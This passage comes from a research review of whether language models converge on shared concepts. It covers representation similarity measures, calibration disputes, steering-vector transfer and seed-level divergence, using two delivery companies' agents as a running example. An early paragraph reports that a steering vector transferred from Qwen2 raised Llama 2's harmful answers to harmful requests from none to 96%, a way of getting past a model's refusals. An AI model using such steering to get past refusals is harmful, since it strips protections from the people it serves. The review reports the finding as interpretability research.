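The experiments covered 11 concepts, including happiness, fear, harmfulness, fairness and the tendency to flatter users. In one case, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to a set of harmful requests without steering, but 96% of its answers were harmful when it was steered with a vector from Qwen2, a model from another company. Transferred vectors often worked as well as the receiving model's own. Random matrices did not work, so the transfer depended on the match between the models.

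Huang and colleagues report that the transferred vector failed to move the second model towards the concept in only 4 of 216 cases. But in their main table, the vector moved the score the wrong way in 10 of the 108 comparisons with an unsteered model, mostly by a small amount.

A stricter test is to fit *T* on texts about one concept and use it to transfer a different one. If the transfer still works, the match between the two models extends beyond the concept used to find it. Huang and colleagues report 17 failures in 216 cases, though in the corresponding table 22 of 108 comparisons went in the wrong direction. The effects were also often much weaker. Vectors for harmfulness produced harmful answers 88% to 98% of the time when *T* was fitted on texts about harm, but 32% to 94% of the time when it was fitted on texts about something else.

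Huang and colleagues measured fairness by counting how often a model used words such as "women" and "female". A vector that changes this count has transferred a habit of wording, but this does not show that two models would agree on a fair way to share the cost of failed deliveries. They also adjusted the strength of the steering by hand for four of the concepts, including fairness and harmfulness. If one model needs stronger steering than another before it treats something as harmful, this adjustment could hide the difference.

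Later work also finds partial success. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors translated by a rotation scored on average 5.6 points lower than the target model's own vectors on how faithfully the output followed the concept. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used transferred vectors to make a model answer in another language. This worked well for some languages but not others, with better results for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Among the individual features the study compared, those that reacted to a text's structure transferred more consistently, while those that reacted to its meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

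Steering can succeed even if the match is poor. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred directions for six emotions between models that process both images and text. In some pairs, the translated directions for emotions in text had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own (an angle of 73 to 80 degrees), but they still steered the target model towards the intended emotions. So a successful transfer shows that two models' concepts overlap, but the overlap may be small.

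Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, distinguish between detecting a concept, as a probe does, and changing behaviour, as steering does, both of which a shared direction might do. They studied truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models from different companies, each with 8 to 12 billion weights. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was almost never the best for steering.

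To compare models, they fitted linear maps on neutral text that had nothing to do with either concept. A steering direction from model A goes through the map from A to B. A probe from A can read only A's representations, so the map from B to A first converts B's representations for it. They judged each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of performance that survives the transfer is

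(AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the model's own probe − 0.5).

If a model's own probe scores 0.90 and the transferred one 0.85, for example, the transferred probe keeps 87.5%. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept between 81% and 91%. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, only three comparisons met Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria for a clear result, so the difference is at most a tendency.

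This is better evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score for a whole layer, because it concerns one named concept at a time and the maps were fitted without any examples of that concept. Steering also tests what a state does in the rest of the network, which is roughly what Landau and Keren ask for. But an AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples. The two agents with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 rank every action in the same order, so a probe for harm would transfer between them perfectly, but they would still disagree on one action in ten.

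## How much of the measured convergence survives closer testing

Supporters and critics of the platonic representation hypothesis agree that trained models resemble one another more than they would by chance, but disagree about what becomes more alike as models improve. It could be the whole arrangement of inputs, as the hypothesis requires, or only which inputs are close to each other, or only a rough division into categories. In 2026, four research groups tested these possibilities, mainly with images and captions like those that Huh and colleagues had used. The retailer's and the courier's agents both work with text, and two language models match much better than a language model and a vision model do.

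### The trend with capability after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs in total, and corrected every score for the similarity that shuffled inputs would produce. They then calculated how closely the scores followed the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
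|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap correlates with capability as strongly after calibration as before. CKA and Procrustes lose about half of their correlation with capability, and the corrected version of CKA loses all of it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence on a common overall arrangement came mostly from the size of the models. They also prove that width raises CKA even between related models. For example, if the true value is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as both models become wider, unless the number of inputs grows too.

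After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Under the hypothesis, similarity should grow with capability. Calibration removed most of that growth, but a correlation of 0.45 remained.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration procedure itself can cause this loss. They prove that the average CKA after shuffling is

√(PR_A · PR_B) / (*n* − 1),

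where *n* is the number of inputs and PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which a layer's vectors vary. This baseline differs from layer to layer. Because Gröger and colleagues took the best score over all layers before calibrating, the threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest baseline, and those need not be the layers that match best.

Suppose the best-matching layers of a small language model and a vision model score 0.30, and those of a larger language model and the same vision model score 0.36. After shuffling, both pairs of layers score only 0.05. But another layer of the small model scores 0.10 after shuffling, and another layer of the large model scores 0.25. If the higher shuffled scores are used as thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.22 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one, so the larger model looks like the worse match.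 If the threshold is 0.05 for both, the calibrated scores are 0.26 and 0.33.

In all four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested, the threshold followed the highest baseline. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA and from 0.89 to about zero for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last layer of each model, calibration never changed the direction of the trend. They conclude that whether overall arrangements converge is still an open question.

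Their explanation doesn't fit all the results. They had predicted that calibrating each combination of layers before taking the best would preserve the trend for LLaMA, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88. They also had only three sizes of LLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibration hardly changed the trend of the width-corrected CKA in their tests, but removed it in the table above. The difference may be because they looked at size within each family, while Gröger and colleagues looked at capability across families.

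Capping extreme neuron values before the comparison can matter just as much, though it looks like a minor step. Huh and colleagues did this before scaling each vector to the same length, and later studies copied them. With capping, the correlation between model size and similarity for BLOOMZ at middle depth was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without capping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour overlap is therefore sensitive to this step too, even though calibration barely affects it.

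### Shared neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, based on the contrast between the two kinds of measure. They hypothesise that neural networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which inputs they represent as similar. They named the hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*.

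They found no such agreement on distances, even short ones. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. So two models might both place the hospital note next to a pharmacy order and a medical appointment, but one might put the pharmacy order twice as far away as the other does. As with the six terms on a line, this difference can change which records an agent protects.

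They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the platonic one, which implies theirs but claims more. They don't know why neighbours would converge when the overall arrangement does not.

You and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they compared local links (each input's ten nearest neighbours) and global links (those of the minimum spanning tree), each with and without distances. For the versions with distances, they gave every link that two models share a weight of

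*w* = exp( −|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / τ ),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

When the measures ignored distances, both local and global similarity generally rose with model size, even after calibration. When they included distances, both scores fell at nearly the same rate. At a tolerance of τ = 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%, and at τ = 0.01 both kept about 6%. These figures suggest that the length of a shared link typically differs by roughly 10% to 20% between two models. Similarity also grew less with model size as the tolerance became stricter. The results were similar for video and text, and with a second definition of distance that follows the local shape of the cloud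 of points.

You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are. Their finding about distances agrees with Gröger et al.'s. Their finding about global links is less secure, because the spanning-tree score used to measure them partly repeats the nearest-neighbour score used for local links. Shi et al. found that links to nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the tree links that a vision model and a language model shared. That would explain why You et al.'s local and global scores are almost perfectly correlated (0.968) across the 204 model pairs. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. It was unclear whether that match grows with model size in BLOOMZ, the model family tested.

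Two models' distances could also differ harmlessly. If one model stretched large distances more than the other, both would still rank pairs in the same order, and a conversion table could translate between them. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the best straight-line conversion between the squared distances of each vision model and each language model, then allowing any conversion that keeps the distances in order. The extra freedom typically explained about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less, so the models do differ on which things are more alike.

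### Larger comparison sets

Alexei Efros, who had told Quanta Magazine he thinks the platonic hypothesis is wrong, tested it with three colleagues in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They suspected that 1,024 images are too few. If a small collection contains only two photographs of cars, any competent model will treat them as neighbours. In a collection of a million, a vision model may match a car to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model may match its caption to one about the same make. The models can therefore disagree even when both matches are sensible.

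The researchers compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. As they enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. Most of the matches they inspected in the larger sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as slightly different crops of the same picture. The overlap was still thousands of times higher than chance, so the two models are clearly related, but fewer than one in a hundred of their close neighbours were the same.

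When the researchers set *k* to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. But the nearest 1% of a million items is 10,000 items, which is closer to a category than to a set of near-matches. In a set of a million, more capable language models matched DINOv2 better on the nearest 1% but not on the nearest ten items.

Shi and colleagues found a similar drop on another collection of captioned images, where the typical overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. They attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives the same explanation and differs mainly in emphasis. The finer scale is often the relevant one for an agreement. The retailer and the courier are more likely to argue about two delivery notes that differ in one phrase than about whether a hospital note resembles a shoe size.

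### Longer captions and newer models

Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so the models may differ only because they receive different information. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by having Google's Gemini describe each image at several lengths, from under 15 words to over 1,000. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, the similarity between vision and language models, measured by RSA, rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the captions got longer, but stopped rising at about 250 words. Giving a million images captions of about 500 words raised neighbour overlap but did not prevent the drop in larger sets.

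The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. This is plausible but not certain, because a vision model may still have information that no caption includes, and a longer caption does not necessarily add details that distinguish one photograph from another.

Another test looked for the level of detail at which the agreement breaks down, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75 when the comparison kept only the three directions in which each model's vectors varied most, and it fell to 0.55 when all directions were included. Including all directions lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models.

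Category averages matched better across models than individual photographs did. When the researchers replaced each category with the average of its photographs, RSA was 0.79 between vision and language models and at least 0.94 between two vision models, so the vision-language similarity was about 84% of the similarity between vision models. For the order of photographs within a category, the proportion was not much worse, at 77% to 85%. This suggests that the models share some structure finer than categories.

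Part of the low neighbour overlap comes from the measure. Real images and captions don't correspond one to one, so the researchers tested sets with up to 12 images per caption. Overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA on the same data stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Overlap fell because an image's nearest neighbours became other images with the same caption, while the caption's neighbours were still captions of different images. The researchers attribute the drop to a flaw in the method and don't treat it as evidence against convergence.

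The hypothesis also predicts that newer, more capable language models will match vision models even more closely. *Back into Plato's Cave* fitted a line relating test scores to overlap for 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Predictions based on scores in science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic were worse than guessing the newer models' average. Overlap had levelled off, including for newer models not trained to follow instructions. Predictions based on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction were somewhat better, so the trend partly continued on those tests. When similarity was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA instead, the trend did not continue on any of the six tests.

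This is good evidence that a better language model doesn't automatically match DINOv2 better, but weak evidence that language models have stopped becoming more like one another. The vision models stayed the same throughout, although the match levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. The original Wikipedia captions are also very short, and in the same study short captions limited the match whichever language model was used. The newest models in the test date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best.

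### Where the papers contradict one another

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Gröger and colleagues say that "local" similarity remains, meaning similarity among the ten nearest of 1,024 items, or about 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* calls that same 1% "coarse". Both descriptions are fair, and neither paper disputes the other's measurement.

The CKA results conflict less than they seem to, because two kinds of model can be quite similar on this measure without becoming more similar as they improve. With long captions of ImageNet photographs, the CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the CKA between vision models, even after calibration. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA grew little as models became more capable.

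The remaining factual dispute is whether models' overall arrangements become more alike as the models improve. Gröger et al. find little evidence that they do, You et al. find that they do if distances are ignored, and Shi et al. consider the question open. All three used much the same models and images, so the answer depends on choices about layers, calibration and extreme values. Until researchers can justify those choices independently, none of the three answers is a safe basis for an argument about shared concepts.

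Shi and colleagues propose a general theory to prevent such confusion. They treat each study as applying a criterion, made up of a relation to compare, a tolerance, a scale and a procedure. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Under the platonic hypothesis, models agree on all distances, which is the strongest criterion in this scheme, but the main evidence for the hypothesis is neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest. A pair of models can pass the neighbour-overlap test and still fail the distance test.

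The weak match between images and text counts against the strong form of the platonic hypothesis, in which all capable models share one description of reality. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's natural latents, because two models could arrange photographs quite differently and still both contain a variable for the temperature of the scene. None of the four papers tested for individual variables.

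### Two models that both read text

The results are much better when both models receive the same kind of input.

| Test | Vision and language | Two vision models | Two language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nearest neighbour, sets of up to 1 million | 0.058, falling about fiftyfold | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Share of the overlap at *k* = 10 that remains in a set 64 times larger | 9% | 42% | 96% |
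| RSA | 0.55 (ImageNet) | 0.82 to 0.95 (ImageNet) | 0.92 to 0.99 (Wikipedia images, Gemini captions) |

The first and third rows come from *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the second follows from the rates of decline Shi and colleagues measured. Two language models still agree in large collections where a vision model and a language model no longer do. The failures described above therefore don't directly apply to the retailer and the courier. They would if the courier's agent judged photographs of doorsteps and the retailer's agent judged written reports of the same deliveries.

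The first two rows, however, make language models look more alike than they generally are, because each row compares closely related models. The first compares a smaller and a larger version of OpenLLaMA, and the second compares copies of one Pythia model that differ only in their random seed. Agents from two companies would have less in common. Even between the two versions of OpenLLaMA, the nearest neighbour differed for about four captions in ten.

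The most relevant result for such agents comes from *Back into Plato's Cave*, which compared how six language models from different families and developers ranked the similarity of photograph descriptions within a single ImageNet category, such as one breed of dog. Their RSA scores were between 0.94 and 0.98, so the models agreed closely even on fine distinctions.

An RSA score can be converted into a rough estimate of how often two models differ on which of two pairs of items is more alike. If the distances between items follow a bell curve, models with an RSA of 0.98 differ about 6% of the time, and those with an RSA of 0.94 about 11%. At 0.55, the score for vision and language, they differ about 31% of the time, while unrelated models would differ half the time. Two language models are thus far closer than a language model and a vision model, but they would still differ on roughly one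 comparison in ten.

The length of the text also matters. On the original Wikipedia captions, often just a few words long, the RSA between two language models from different families was only 0.75. By the same conversion, the models would disagree on about 22% of comparisons. The researchers attribute the low score to the captions rather than to the models, since scores were high for every length of Gemini caption. But an agent can't choose how much a customer writes, and a message like "Leave next door, in hospital till Fri" is closer to a Wikipedia caption than to a 500-word description.

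Shared wording may also account for some of the high scores. When two models read the same long descriptions, both will probably represent descriptions with many words in common as similar. In practice, agents may read different wording, as when the retailer's agent reads the original note and the courier's agent reads a summary of it.

### What photographs of objects leave untested

The descriptions in these tests cover only what a camera can record, because the researchers told Gemini to be factual and describe only what it could see in the image. This allows a clean comparison with vision models, but it excludes most of what makes information sensitive, such as who will receive it, why they want it and what the customer agreed to. Six models may agree closely on how similar two photographs of a spaniel are and still disagree on how similar a medical appointment is to a gym visit.

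ImageNet's categories are also settled in advance. Each photograph comes with a label, and the test measures how models order the photographs under that label, not whether they would put the same photographs under it. Disputes over "sensitive" are usually about which items the word covers. Two agents can order the items the same way and still draw the line in different places, as the two agents did that drew the line for harm at 0.6 and 0.7.

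A high average score can also hide disagreement about one small feature. Most of a delivery note is about where to leave the parcel, so two models could score well even if they differed on whether the note reveals an illness.

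## Whether convergence comes from the world or from shared training

The six language models that ranked photograph descriptions so similarly came from different developers, but they had probably learned from much of the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Nearly all language models also use the same basic network design, the transformer, and developers tune them in similar ways. So the models may be alike because they describe the same world, or because their developers trained them similarly.

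The cause of convergence matters when one agent's training is unusual. Suppose the courier trains its own model on ten years of delivery logs and drivers' reports that no other company has. If models converge because they learn about the same world, the courier's agent should still have concepts that match those of the retailer's agent, since both deal with the same streets, parcels and customers. If they converge because they share training text and designs, there is little reason to expect a match.

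### Where the two explanations differ

| Test | If the world causes the match | If shared training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Train two models on separate data about the same things | They match if both learn the subject well | They match less as their data and tasks overlap less |
| Group capable models by similarity | They form a single group | They form groups by dataset or design |
| Use inputs unlike the training data | Models that still perform well still match | The match fails, or depends on design |
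| Compare untrained networks | They are less alike than trained ones | Networks of the same design may already be alike |

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of separate groups in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. "Umwelt" is biology's term for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, and Bosch and colleagues argue that a bigger brain and more data would not give it human representations. They expect systems to differ systematically, according to their data, design and goals, whereas if there were one best representation, the remaining differences should look like random errors.

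Convergence can come partly from the world and partly from shared training. Models learn about the world through their training data, so an experiment that changes the data may also change how much of the world both models have learned about.

### Varying the data and the tasks

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models of the same design and varied the proportion of training examples each pair shared, from none to all. CKA generally rose with the overlap for both image classifiers and language models, even on test data from other sources. But even the pairs with no examples in common were trained on two parts of the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the training data comes from different sources.

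To separate the effect of the task from that of the data, the researchers made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, and trained both models in each pair on the same images. In one setting, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other settings, the two models' labels shared one attribute or all three. The more attributes the labels shared, the more similar the models' representations were, as measured by CKA, even though the images were the same in every setting.

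They also used mutual information to measure how well the degree of overlap predicts the CKA score. The mutual information was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. This is only weak evidence that tasks matter more than data, because the figure for tasks comes from one network design and one set of images.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a common world can be enough for models to converge. The "world" was a map of 5,075 real cities. The models saw only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates, and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are. Models trained on one kind of question each arranged the cities quite differently from one another, even when they answered accurately. Models trained on two or three kinds had a CKA of about 0.85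 in most of the layers compared, even when they shared no kind of question.

Shared questions can't explain that match, and the network's design can't explain the increase, since the single-question models had the same design. However, every question depended on the same two coordinates, so the questions had much more in common than the courier's logs and the retailer's orders do.

Park also added 100 invented cities to a model already trained on all seven kinds of question. When the extra training included distance questions, the new cities did not fit into the model's existing map, and the errors in recovering their positions were nearly ten times larger than without those questions. So even if two models match after their initial training, they may not match on what a developer adds later, such as a new category of customer. These were small models, and the experiment did not compare two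 companies' additions.

### Untrained networks

Usama and Chang ran their 800 problems through untrained versions of the 14 models, whose weights were still random. The average CKA between untrained models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. CKA's bias towards wide layers can't explain these results, because the chance level for neighbour overlap here is below 1%.

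They conclude that transformers start out alike because of their common design and training makes them less alike. The control does show that a high score between two trained transformers doesn't establish that they learned the same things. It also counts against a simple version of the platonic hypothesis, in which training steadily makes models more similar.

It doesn't show that design explains what trained models still have in common. An untrained network mixes the words of a text at random, but texts that share many words still tend to get similar vectors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that a representation depends on the test inputs as well as on the model. Untrained models would probably place "in hospital until Friday" close to "on Hospital Road until Friday". Training should separate the two phrases in both models, because one reveals an illness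 and the other an address. If training also made the models differ in many other ways, their overall score would fall even though they now agreed on a distinction that matters to the customer.

The trained networks' score also depends heavily on the layers compared. CKA was zero at the input layer and high in the middle layers, and Usama and Chang attribute this rise to learning. But untrained networks also score highly, so some or all of the rise could happen without learning.

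A small comparison in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that model design matters. Three models that process text in one direction had a higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes it in both directions. Design predicted similarity better than developer or data source did. But neighbour overlap didn't distinguish the two designs, and the paper doesn't establish the cause.

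### Models of molecules and materials

Models of matter are a favourable test of the world explanation, because the same physical laws apply whatever data a model learns from. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read molecules written as strings of text, while others take the positions of atoms in space. On familiar materials, the more accurately a model predicted energy, the more closely its representations resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium.

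Shared data may account for part of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a collection also used to train UMA Medium and many of the other models. A model trained on OMat24 should predict energies for these materials well, and it may also resemble UMA Medium because both learned from the same data. On these materials, models of different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models of the same design trained on different data.

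MACE-OFF, a model trained on small organic molecules, is an exception especially relevant to the courier. It predicted the molecules' energies accurately but represented them differently from other accurate models, most of which had learned from materials. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its representations are less general, but the result fits the shared-training explanation just as well. It also shows that a specialized model can perform well without representing its inputs the way more general models do.

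The researchers also tested the materials models on large molecules far outside their training data. Nearly all performed poorly, and their representations contained much the same incomplete information. The models now grouped by design instead of by dataset. The overall arrangement of molecules in their representations was even more alike than for familiar materials, although the close neighbours of each molecule matched less. Two agents could likewise represent an unfamiliar record the same way because both models leave out the detail that makes it sensitive.

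### Models that predict the effects of actions

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, and an agent can use these predictions to plan. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* tests whether such models converge in five simulated environments, including a maze and one where the agent has to move a rope. All the predictors had the same transformer design, but each received its images through a different vision model, which stayed fixed during training.

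Two predictors that used the vision models SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference predictor as they trained. This similarity did not come only from the vision models that supplied their inputs, because early in training predictors usually matched less well than those vision models did, and the match then often improved. A shared training goal can therefore make models more alike even when their inputs differ.

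The predictor that used ResNet, an older kind of vision model, stayed dissimilar to the reference in all five environments. In the maze it succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than three predictors that matched the reference closely (72% to 74%), so poor performance doesn't fully explain the dissimilarity. Those three used larger versions of the reference's vision model, so in the maze, similarity between vision models predicted the match better than success rate did.

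The researchers also stitched the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. In the maze, every combination succeeded in at least 72% of trials. In a harder environment with a wall, the first half of the SigLIP predictor combined with the second half of the MAE predictor succeeded half the time, but the reverse combination never succeeded.

All the predictors for each environment learned from the same simulator, with the same goal, so the experiment can't show whether predictors trained on separate records of the same environment would converge.

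### Human records of the world

Bosch and colleagues argue that most published comparisons cover a narrow range of possible systems. People took the photographs, mostly in places where people live, and chose the categories that many models learn. Developers also borrow ideas from the human brain when they design networks. If the argument is right, models place "hospital" near "ambulance" because people photograph and write about the two together. A system that learned from other records might group things differently.

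The opposing argument is that the world constrains those records. A photographer chooses where to point the camera but not what light reaches it. People have recorded hospitals for many different purposes, so features common to all their records are unlikely to come only from one group's choices. Bosch and colleagues accept that some basic features may be common to all animals, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. Landau and Keren suggest a modest reading of the platonic hypothesis that fits both arguments, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. That structure includes both the world and how people record it.

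*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this beyond the everyday world, using telescope images of galaxies and models trained mostly on ordinary pictures. The models whose representations contained more information about a galaxy's mass, distance and star formation also had higher neighbour overlap, but not higher CKA. The same pattern held between galaxy images and spectra, which record the light at each wavelength. The model for spectra had not been trained on ordinary pictures, and the two kinds of data have little in common except the galaxies themselves. This is good evidence that the world can produce shared neighbourhoods.

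But a later study found that a formula for reading a variable from one set of representations can fail on another, even when their neighbourhoods match. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) compared representations of the same galaxies from different instruments and found matching neighbourhoods in all 139 comparisons, though larger models did not match better. In one test, they gave each network images from two telescopes and fitted a linear formula to predict redshift, a measure of distance, from the network's vectors for one telescope's images. The formula explained about half of the variation in redshift on images from that telescope, but it always did worse than guessing the average on images from the other.

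The test used the same galaxies and the same network, so the difference between the records caused the failure. The vectors may still have contained the information, since a simple shift in them is enough to make a fixed formula fail, and refitting the formula could solve the problem. Someone who wanted to use a probe from the retailer's model to read "sensitive" off the courier's model would likewise need to check the probe on the courier's own records.

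### Which agents can expect to match

When two general-purpose agents handle ordinary text, their concepts should match whether convergence comes from the world or from shared training. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes, but this hardly matters while both agents work with material like their training data. If their models come from the same supplier, shared training probably makes the match closer, but it may also give them the same errors.

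The courier's specialised agent is a harder case. There is some reason to expect a match on "delivered before noon" or "kept below 8 °C", because time and temperature are features of the world, but only if the agent was trained on several tasks that depend on them. "Sensitive" depends on what people mind others knowing, which is much easier to learn from people's writing than from delivery logs. An agent trained only on logs may never learn what the word means. If the courier tunes a general language model on the logs instead, the agent has a better chance of keeping the ordinary meaning, though the tuning could still change how it applies the word.

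Neither explanation gives much assurance about a kind of record that is new to both agents, such as the results of a genetic test released after they were trained. Their models may still represent these records similarly, but the materials models represented large molecules similarly and still got their energies wrong.

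## Whether models agree on rare concepts

A genetic test released after training would be new to both agents. More often, a record is just rare, and each model's training data included only a few examples like it.

An average score reveals little about rare records. Suppose the retailer's and the courier's agents give the same verdict on 99% of ordinary records but on only half of the rare ones, which make up 1% of the total. Their overall agreement is still 98.5%. A random sample of 200 records has a 13% chance of containing no rare ones. Models can also be expected to disagree more on rare items because they have few examples to learn from, so chance events in training have more influence on what they learn.

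### Five copies of the same model

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this influence in small models from the Pythia family. For each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they compared five copies that differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. They ran the copies on the same English text, covering 4,662 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position they compared the probabilities that two copies gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

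KL = Σ *p*(*s*) · log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)],

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the two copies' probabilities for token *s*. The divergence is zero if the copies make identical predictions. If one copy gives "Friday" 80% and "Monday" 20%, and the other gives each 50%, it is 0.19.

The copies did not become steadily more alike. Their training had four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What the copies learn | Divergence between copies |
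|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens remain about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, whatever the context | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | How to make better use of long contexts | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

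All the copies kept getting better at predicting text, even while they grew apart. The smallest models barely reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started.

The copies ended up close on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended up further apart on infrequent tokens than they were before training.

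That last finding is less worrying than it sounds. The copies agree before training only because none of them has learned anything, so each gives all tokens about the same probability. Fehlauer and colleagues also sorted their results by the token that came next. Their results therefore show that copies make different predictions just before a rare word appears, but not whether they interpret the word differently after reading it. The agents only have to read the rare words, which customers write in delivery notes. The study also measures predictions rather than concepts or verdicts, and even its largest model is tiny compared with those behind commercial agents.

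### Traces of the random start

Work on vocabulary embeddings suggests a mechanism. A language model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors, which start out random, are the input to its first layer. In standard training, a token's vector changes only when that token appears in the current batch of text, so a rare token's vector is updated less often.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, looked for the effect in two larger models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between the words in each group before and after training. Only the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their random starting positions. In most other groups, words that started close together by chance still tended to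 be closer after training.

Two models with different random starts would keep different traces of those starts, which could explain some of their disagreement on rare words. But Papadimitriou and Prince did not compare models with different starts, and later layers might compensate for the traces. Their ten groups of words also include only fairly common ones. Rarer words presumably keep stronger traces, though their representations continue to improve late in training. In the last 85% of training, the largest changes were rare technical nouns moving closer to their plurals.

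### Features that recur and features that don't

To compare models one concept at a time, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates a model's vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant. Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength. On any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. If one model has a feature for hospital stays and another has none, the second model may still have the concept.

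The feature may instead seem to be missing because the sparse autoencoder failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same part of the same model, Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random seeds. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. In a smaller model, the features that were active least often did not recur in any other run, and neither did many fairly common ones.

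Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. The features that almost never recurred across runs were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Many responded to spelling or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Taken together, however, they covered much the same region of the model's space in every run, even though the individual features differed. A rare concept may therefore be present in both models even if no single feature matches. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) supports this, reporting that whole groups of features for one concept match more consistently across language models than single features do.

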